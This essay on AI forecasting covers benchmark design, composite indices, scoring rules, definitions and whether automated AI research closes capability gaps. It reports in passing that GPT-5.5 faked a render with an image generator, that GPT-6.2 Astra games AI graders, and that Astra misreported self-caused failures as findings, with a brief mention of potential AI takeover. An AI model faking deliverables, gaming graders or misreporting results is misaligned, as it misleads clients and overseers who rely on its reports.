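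In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six.

Unusually, Christiano also published how much a gold medal would change his other forecasts. A win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

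These numbers show how strongly he connected success in mathematics with broader AI progress. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 40% is 2 to 3, so he treated an AI gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Given his overall figure of 8% for a gold medal, those two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%. Four years without a gold medal would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%, because an expected failure changes a forecast much less than an unlikely success can.

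Christiano scored the bet in bits. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the result counted. But neither model solved number six, so the event he had given less than a 4% chance did not happen. Anyone who had picked the hardest problem as the test would have seen the same models fail. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

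#### How much the medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed very little about AI abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale from 5 to 50. He rated the five problems that AI systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50, a rating he had given to only two other problems since 2000. One of Google's language models had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where the results could have shown something new.

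Epoch also warned before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, that the medal's colour would not be the informative part. A medal depends heavily on which problems come up. Replying to Christiano in 2022, a former jury member of a harder contest noted that a purpose-built program could perhaps have scored 35 of the 42 points in 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem. In 2025, five full solutions earned the same 35 points.

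How hard a problem was for people was also a poor guide to how hard it was for the models. No public model solved the first problem, which was the easiest for people. A person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle of dots leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion.

Epoch did see progress in reliability, because the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved. Its verdict is compatible with Christiano's planned change of mind, because he started from what people knew in 2022 and Epoch from what they knew in the summer of 2025. AlphaProof and the spring's results had provided much of the evidence in between. A forecaster who had already responded to those should not have counted them again when the medals came. Epoch concluded only that one could not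 tell from this exam whether the models had new abilities, and did not claim that progress in mathematics had slowed.

### One test or a composite

A single test is useful only while models can solve some but not all of it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Before that period, the game was of little use for comparing models, and comparing them now requires a harder setting.

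The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one ability, θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores through an S-shaped curve like METR's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the predicted score. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model two units above it should score 88%. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability, so it can rate a model that has results on only some of the benchmarks, and new benchmarks can replace old ones as models solve them.

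The formula gives each model a single ability score, and Epoch AI cautions that the index draws mostly on programming and mathematics. A model that is excellent at proofs will therefore score very well even if it is very bad at laundry.

Separate scores for each domain show some differences that the composite score hides. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable scored 167, so a forecaster interested in automated programming would have ranked Fable first.

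Comparing points across domains is harder. When Epoch built a mathematics index in April, it stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match the main index:

score = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

Any domain indexed this way will show a 20-point gain between those two models, however large the real improvement was. If GPT-5 had been only slightly better than Sonnet at folding shirts, and a later model improved by the same amount, the later model would score 170 in that domain. An index like this can show whether progress in a domain has sped up since GPT-5, but not that two domains have advanced equally far.

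### The average or the weakest skill

A composite also needs a rule for combining strong and weak results. Suppose an AI scores 90% in mathematics, software and writing but only 10% in handling objects. The rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70% |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 52% |
| Harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of 1/score) | 30% |
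| Weakest skill | 10% |

The scoring rule makes a large difference for real models. A reader of Epoch's work reports that GPT-5 scores about 57% on a test of ten mental abilities, but only about 24% under a rule that penalises uneven scores across them.

The right rule depends on who does the rest of the work. If a company can give the AI the tasks it does well and keep people on the others, the average gives some indication of how much work will shift to AI. If an AI has to do everything itself, as it would to survive without people, the date depends on its weakest essential skill. In the calculation that opened this section, the geometric mean of the two starting horizons is 14 minutes, which gives a wait of 3.2 years at the faster rate. That is a year too late for an outcome that needs only the stronger domain, and almost a year too early for one that needs both.

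An AI's weakest skill matters to a forecast only if the predicted outcome requires that skill. Carrying out a cyber attack doesn't require loading a washing machine, so an AI's failure at that task is no reason to predict a later date for an attack.

### Tests that are easy to score

Models improve unusually fast on tasks that a program can score, because developers can train them on those tasks. Epoch found that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times faster than other models on three of its four measures. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting, though it also has only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Whether a forecaster finds a speed-up in programming could therefore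 depend on which test they use.

#### Automatic judges

Some testers use an AI judge to score open-ended work cheaply. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the makers of the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of people. They adjusted the judge on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, at about 3%, and then gave it the work of two newer models.

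| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it exaggerated the differences between them. From the older models to Opus 4.8, the pass rate rose about 2.5-fold by human grading and almost sixfold by the judge's. On a logarithmic scale, the judge's grades would have made progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

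GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows why. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good picture. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, and current AI is weak at that kind of computer use. Better training could make the problem worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

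#### Missing answers and partial credit

Scores also depend on how testers count tasks that a model refuses. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes redirect a request meant for Fable 5 to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one including the weaker model's answers and one counting each refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

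The newer Fable 5.2 had the same problem on a smaller scale. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the organisers left out nine that went to a fallback model. Fable scored 72.8% on those 113. Its score on all 122 would have been 67.4% if it had scored zero on the other nine and 74.8% if it had done them perfectly, so Astra's lead could be anywhere from 3.5 to 10.9 points.

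*OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on the Polish site Tabletowo, lists Fable 5.2's scores on six work tests, which range from 83.5% for turning drawings into 3D parts to 7.2% for legal analysis. This elevenfold gap may overstate how much worse Fable is at law, because the legal test passes a piece of work only if it meets every requirement. If a model met each of an assignment's 50 requirements 95% of the time, it would pass about 8% of such assignments (0.95⁵⁰). At 97% per requirement, it would pass 22%. A forecaster who looked only at finished work would see the pass rate almost triple, even though performance on each requirement had improved only slightly.

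Many benchmarks have faults. Epoch reviewed eight in October and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It could not find enough information to judge the other four.

### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index tries to avoid artificial tasks by using jobs that clients commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and are worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. A project counts as automated if human judges think a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

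When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of projects. The latest published record is 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, the first model in the Fable series. In other words, the record went from six projects to 38 in under eight months. How soon AI will automate half of them depends on what one assumes will stay constant:

| Assumption | Months from 15.8% to 50% |
|---|---|
| The score rises by the same number of points each month | 21 |
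| The odds of success grow by the same factor each month | 7 |
| The score grows by the same factor each month | 5 |

These waits are based on the earlier rise lasting exactly eight months. The last assumption can't hold for long, because it would put the score above 100% after another eight months. The other two fit the two data points equally well. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as the choice of tasks.

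Part of the rise also comes from a better setup. The testers gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised each draft, and they gave Fable a budget of $150 per project. The 15.8% pass rate is still low. None of the three examples of Fable's work that the Center for AI Safety displays would satisfy a client. Its engagement ring, for instance, has crude prongs.

The date calculation from the start of this section doesn't work for these projects, because models succeed about as often on long ones as on short ones. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The time horizon works for software, but a forecaster who uses it to date the automation of all remote work assumes that success also falls with task length in other kinds of work.

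#### When 65% is a failure

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six AI models tasks from the work of Epoch's employees, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

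Some of Astra's mistakes were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The models generally did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, than when they had to infer what was wanted from examples.

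Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* These two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but both fell short. So a model can lead the composite index without being able to take over the work of the people who compile it.

But these tests can make progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always look difficult. The 65% average also doesn't show how close AI's work on each task is to being accepted. If many tasks are close, a modest improvement could let employers hand several kinds of work to AI within a few months, after a long period in which benchmark scores rose but jobs hardly changed.

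#### Whose work to sample

OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in industries that contribute heavily to GDP. On a second, internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. This gain is little help in forecasting dates without the starting score, because a rise from 50% to 56.2% would remove about an eighth of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 96.2% would remove more than three-fifths.

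In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject sampling work by its share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few areas, since the best models are already too expensive to be worth using for many ordinary tasks. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

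Their choice is better for forecasting a decisive effect, because it covers several of the abilities that might produce one, but worse for forecasting when output will double. It samples the fields where its makers already expect AI to matter most, so a high score would be little evidence of how well AI can do the work in the building sites and hospitals that make up much of the economy.

### Definitions that move the date

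The wording of a forecasting question can include or exclude a whole domain, such as robotics. Metaculus has had two well-known questions about general AI. The one about "weakly general" AI requires a system that can pass for a person in conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The more demanding one also requires the system to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

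Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of meeting all the other conditions by 2030, but only a 50% chance of building the car, should answer the robot question with 45% if the two are independent. Removing the car requirement doubles the probability without changing the person's beliefs about AI. If one person answers the robot question and another answers the weaker one, their forecasts can therefore differ even if they agree about AI.

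In his One Useful Thing essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match the majority of human experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there by this definition, but he probably couldn't have said so if the definition had included physical work.

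Legal and practical conditions can matter as much as ability. The original Olympiad challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky disliked this condition and said his 16% estimate was for the technical ability. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* also leaves the condition out of a similar bet. Under that condition, the unreleased models from Google and OpenAI would not have counted for either bet, however good their proofs were.

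#### Tasks and occupations

Expert forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

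An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of work that a list of "tasks" leaves out. Whatever the reason, the wording changed the answer by more than most arguments about AI would, so either date alone is an incomplete account of what the surveyed experts believe.

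### Auditing a forecast

These steps test how far a forecast depends on its choice of tasks:

1. **Write down the outcome and the abilities it needs.** Cross out any benchmark that tests none of them, and note each ability that no benchmark covers.
2. **Sort the tasks by domain and count them.** If 80% are mathematics and code, treat the result as a forecast for mathematics and code.
3. **Recalculate the date without each domain in turn.** If it moves by years when one domain goes, the forecast rests on that domain, and so should the argument for it.
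4. **Put in the slowest domain the outcome can't do without.** Use its own starting horizon and doubling time, and ask whether people could do that part of the work instead.
5. **Find out how the testers scored the answers.** Look for AI judges, partial credit, refusals and tasks that they left out for some models.
6. **Check that the test stayed the same over time.** Larger budgets and extra attempts can make progress look faster, while removing solved tasks can make it look slower.
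7. **Extend the trend in more than one way.** Try constant gains in points and constant growth in the odds, and give the range of dates if the data can't decide between them.
8. **Compare the benchmark with paid work in the same domain.** Ask what share of the output an employer would accept without corrections.
9. **Read the full conditions of the question or survey.** Look for robots, open-source requirements, cost limits and the difference between tasks and jobs.
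10. **Name a result that would change the forecast, and say by how much.** Do this before the result arrives, as Christiano did, and reduce the change if other evidence gives the news away first.

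## Judging whether automated AI research would close the gaps

Forecasts that extend a trend in each domain assume that AI research keeps changing at about its past rate. If AI systems took over that research, a domain that now looks ten years behind might catch up much sooner, and the uneven abilities of 2026 would be a poor guide to 2028. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. Coding and AI research take place on computers, and programs can check much of the work, such as whether code runs or a new training method reduces a model's errors.
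2. AI companies can therefore automate this work early, while AI is still bad at many other jobs.
3. Automated researchers work around the clock in large numbers and improve AI faster than people did. Each generation of AI is also better at building the next.
4. The automated researchers turn to whatever AI still does badly, including biology, management and robotics.
5. AI soon becomes far better than people at everything.

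This argument requires great skill in only one domain to get started, so an AI's inability to load a washing machine doesn't refute it. Most of the recent evidence concerns the first three steps. Whether the gaps close depends mainly on step 4, because a system that is excellent at improving code may have no quick way to improve a robot's grip.

### AI 2027 and its authors' newer forecasts

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.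 By July 2026, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. Naam objects that the scenario greatly overestimated how long a task AI can complete in real research.

The authors also maintain a mathematical model with two main milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

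Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive by estimating how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would need. This estimate was originally based on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In the update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was one of several changes that moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

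*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the method they have preferred since August, which is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers worked twice as fast with AI, the remainder would be 1, and successive doublings would raise the speed-up to 3, 5, 9 and 17 times. They still have to choose what speed-up counts as an Automated Coder.

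Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR reported on Anthropic's progress. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which the scenario had placed five months later. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

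Others are less sure about the date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once thought a fast takeoff only about 30% likely, now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. As recently as February, a simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

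All of these dates are for automating AI research. An AI could meet both of the AI Futures Project's milestones while being good only at software and AI research. So Mowshowitz treats AI that can do every digital task as a separate milestone, which still would not include robotics.

### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that broad superintelligence would quickly follow even if AI companies fully automated their research. The title refers to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed argues that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would keep getting better at its tests while only appearing to approach superintelligence.

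Reed thinks AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, says one engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence by solving week-long problems one at a time. He adds that if reinforcement learning carried over well to new tasks, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

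Reed argues that the data AI would need to practise most tasks do not exist. The internet is full of advice about running companies and winning elections but has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing these things. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training language models for other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, but it isn't a great player. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position today.

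Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't supply the missing practice. First, automated researchers can't tell whether a skill learned in simulation works on the real task without access to that task. Even in coding, where checking is easy, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers haven't yet decided what they will pay for a new product, and rivals haven't decided how they will respond to it. Reed concludes that AI will have to acquire most skills by working throughout the economy, which takes time.

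#### Learning from fewer examples

People who expect a fast takeoff usually reply that automated researchers could design AI that learns from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this won't help if there are no examples at all. His answer is convincing for an AI that is never used outside the data centre, but AI companies already have customers, so their AI could get some practice, and a little might be enough. Someone who has only read about Dominion will play badly at first but much better after ten games.

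Suppose AI needs 10,000 hours of practice in each of 1,000 occupations, or ten million hours in all. An AI that learned 100 times more efficiently would need only 100,000 hours. If 1,000 copies shared the work and pooled what they learned, each would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Deployment would still be necessary, as Reed says, but it would cause very little delay.

This calculation fails for work whose results take a long time to appear. Running a thousand copies doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years or whether a factory's new supplier will still be reliable next winter. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine, politics and long-term management than for bookkeeping or customer service.

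#### Learning on the job

An AI might also leave the data centre without some skills but learn them very quickly on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. They could make some progress without customers, however, by inventing 100 games and programming languages, training an AI on 90 of them, and counting how many attempts it needs to master the other ten. It is unclear whether a method that did well on this test would also work on a hospital ward, which differs from an invented game much more than invented games differ from each other.

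#### Building more practice

Simulation works best where people know the rules. A simulator can model a rigid cup fairly accurately, but not what voters will want next year. Robotics may therefore be easier for automated researchers to improve than marketing or diplomacy, even though AI is further behind in robotics today.

Reed's point about Mechanize is also weaker than it looks, because building practice environments is largely software work. An engineer who built one environment a week would need about 200 years to build 10,000. If AI could build one in an hour, 1,000 copies would finish in ten hours. Someone would still have to make sure that each environment rewarded the right behaviour, and Reed's doubts about testing a skill without access to the real task fully apply here.

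The case for a fast takeoff has its own weak point at step 4, for which there is little direct evidence. In the training experiments that Hu and colleagues analysed, practice in mathematics and code did not help with law or medicine. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, as Reed would expect. Defenders of step 4 can reply that automated researchers could train AI directly in each domain instead of relying on transfer. The speed of takeoff would then depend on how fast they could get good practice for each domain, which is the problem Reed raised.

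### Research first or the whole economy first

A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argued that Jacob Hilton's forecast might depend on leaving out AI's effect on AI research. In the commenter's view, AI that was superhuman at every easily checked task could do a lot of coding and run some small experiments whose results might hold at larger scales. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast, though full automation would also require skill at some work that programs can't check.

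If everything behind a five-year lag happened three times as fast, the lag would shrink to 20 months. Even so, the commenter thought AI might be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while doing most office jobs worse than people. Someone can believe that AI will speed up AI research and still expect uneven abilities to last for a while.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from research. Trammell and Korinek's findings on growth also suggest this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil and Barnett on the possibility that a shortage of computing power will limit any acceleration of AI research. But economic value is a poor measure of how research affects a forecast. A few thousand automated researchers might add almost nothing to this year's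 GDP and still make robots useful five years sooner.

### How bottlenecks limit a speed-up

If AI makes one part of research much faster, the rest still takes as long as before. When a share f of the work speeds up s times, the whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows the result if AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, and the limit if it does that share instantly.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole speed-up at 100 times | Limit |
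|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI is very fast, the share of the work it can do (f) matters far more than its speed. In these terms, Reed's argument is that f is small outside software. If trials in real homes take half of a household robot's development time, automating everything else can at most halve the total.

The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Then, as a reader of Kwa's analysis of the figure pointed out, they could at most double the number of projects even if coding took no time, so useful code could not rise eightfold.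 Either staff now work differently or much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa infers that coding tools more than double the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Researchers could work differently, for example by replacing a carefully planned experiment with fifty quick ones. If extra code can make up for less of the other work, then making a fraction f of the work s times faster may give an overall speed-up closer to s^f, as in the Cobb–Douglas model of production, a standard one in economics. With half the work 100 times faster, that gives a tenfold speed-up instead of a twofold one. AI might also find a training method that needs less computing power, which would ease the bottleneck directly.

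In other cases the formula is too optimistic. If people have to check the AI's output, and checking takes a tenth as long as the original project did, the 9.2-fold speed-up in the table falls to 4.8. The formula also describes a single moment, but the argument for takeoff depends on each new generation of AI taking over a larger share of the work.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

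The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them.

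METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right but progress only doubled, the bottleneck formula implies that AI was speeding up about 55% of the work. But they may have overestimated the benefit.

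Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that AI slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025, but later models seemed to speed them up. Some developers then declined to take part or held back certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The trial therefore probably missed some of the largest gains.

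The Anthropic assessment is good evidence for step 3, but it has little bearing on step 4 because it measured well-specified tasks. Models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks without getting any better at handling wet dishes.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss:

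L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on OpenAI code that it keeps out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the reported losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

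Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing the company's mathematical breakthroughs, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

If Pachocki is right that better prediction brought these breakthroughs, Reed's view that AI improves one patch at a time is incomplete. OpenAI links losses below 0.8 to new abilities in both mathematics and cybersecurity. But programs can check much of the work in both domains, so reinforcement learning may partly explain these abilities. As Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the record, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster can't use the record to work out when an AI will be able to manage a company or fold a shirt.

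The acceleration is also weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again once that backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

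In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and pointed out that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, so judging these models by loss alone would wrongly rank it as the most capable.

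### Choosing research and carrying it out

Automated researchers would have to choose which ideas to pursue as well as write the code to test them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts.

Success at comparing two ideas doesn't show that AI can think of good ones. Current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues note, so they provide little evidence of how well AI generates research ideas or sets priorities.

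Poor judgment matters less when experiments take little time and compute, because an AI can test a hundred proposals and keep the one that works. That approach is impractical when a single training run occupies a company's computers for months, so judgment matters a lot more there. If companies can't trust models to choose these longer experiments, people will have to choose them, which would keep the share of work that AI can speed up below 100%.

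Agents have struggled to improve work that experts have already refined. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% gain takes people about $2,500 of labour. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, which would buy a gain of about 4% from people. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements, up to a budget of $3,300 at best. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. Newer models may do better.

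### Observations that would favour each side

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff. These figures would show how far AI research is automated, but we would need other observations to tell whether automated research was closing the gaps between domains.

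| What to watch | Gaps will close quickly | Gaps will close slowly |
|---|---|---|
| New tests that developers have not trained for | Scores rise about as fast as in coding | Scores stay flat until developers add suitable training |
| Practice needed to learn an unfamiliar job | Falls sharply with each new generation | Stays about the same |
| First weeks in a real workplace | A model trained entirely in a data centre soon works as well as experienced staff | The model does well on tests but needs months of corrections |
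| Robots with unfamiliar bodies | A model adapts after a few hours of practice | Each new body needs a large new set of data |
| Choosing between research proposals | Models match experts, including on expensive experiments | Experts still choose better when experiments are expensive |
| AI companies' business plans | They sell general systems that customers can use for almost anything | They take over one industry at a time to obtain its data, as Reed suggests |

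The amount of practice an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job is the most informative of these. If that amount fell a hundredfold, Reed could still be right that AI has to learn from the real world, but it might learn any job with quick feedback in only weeks.
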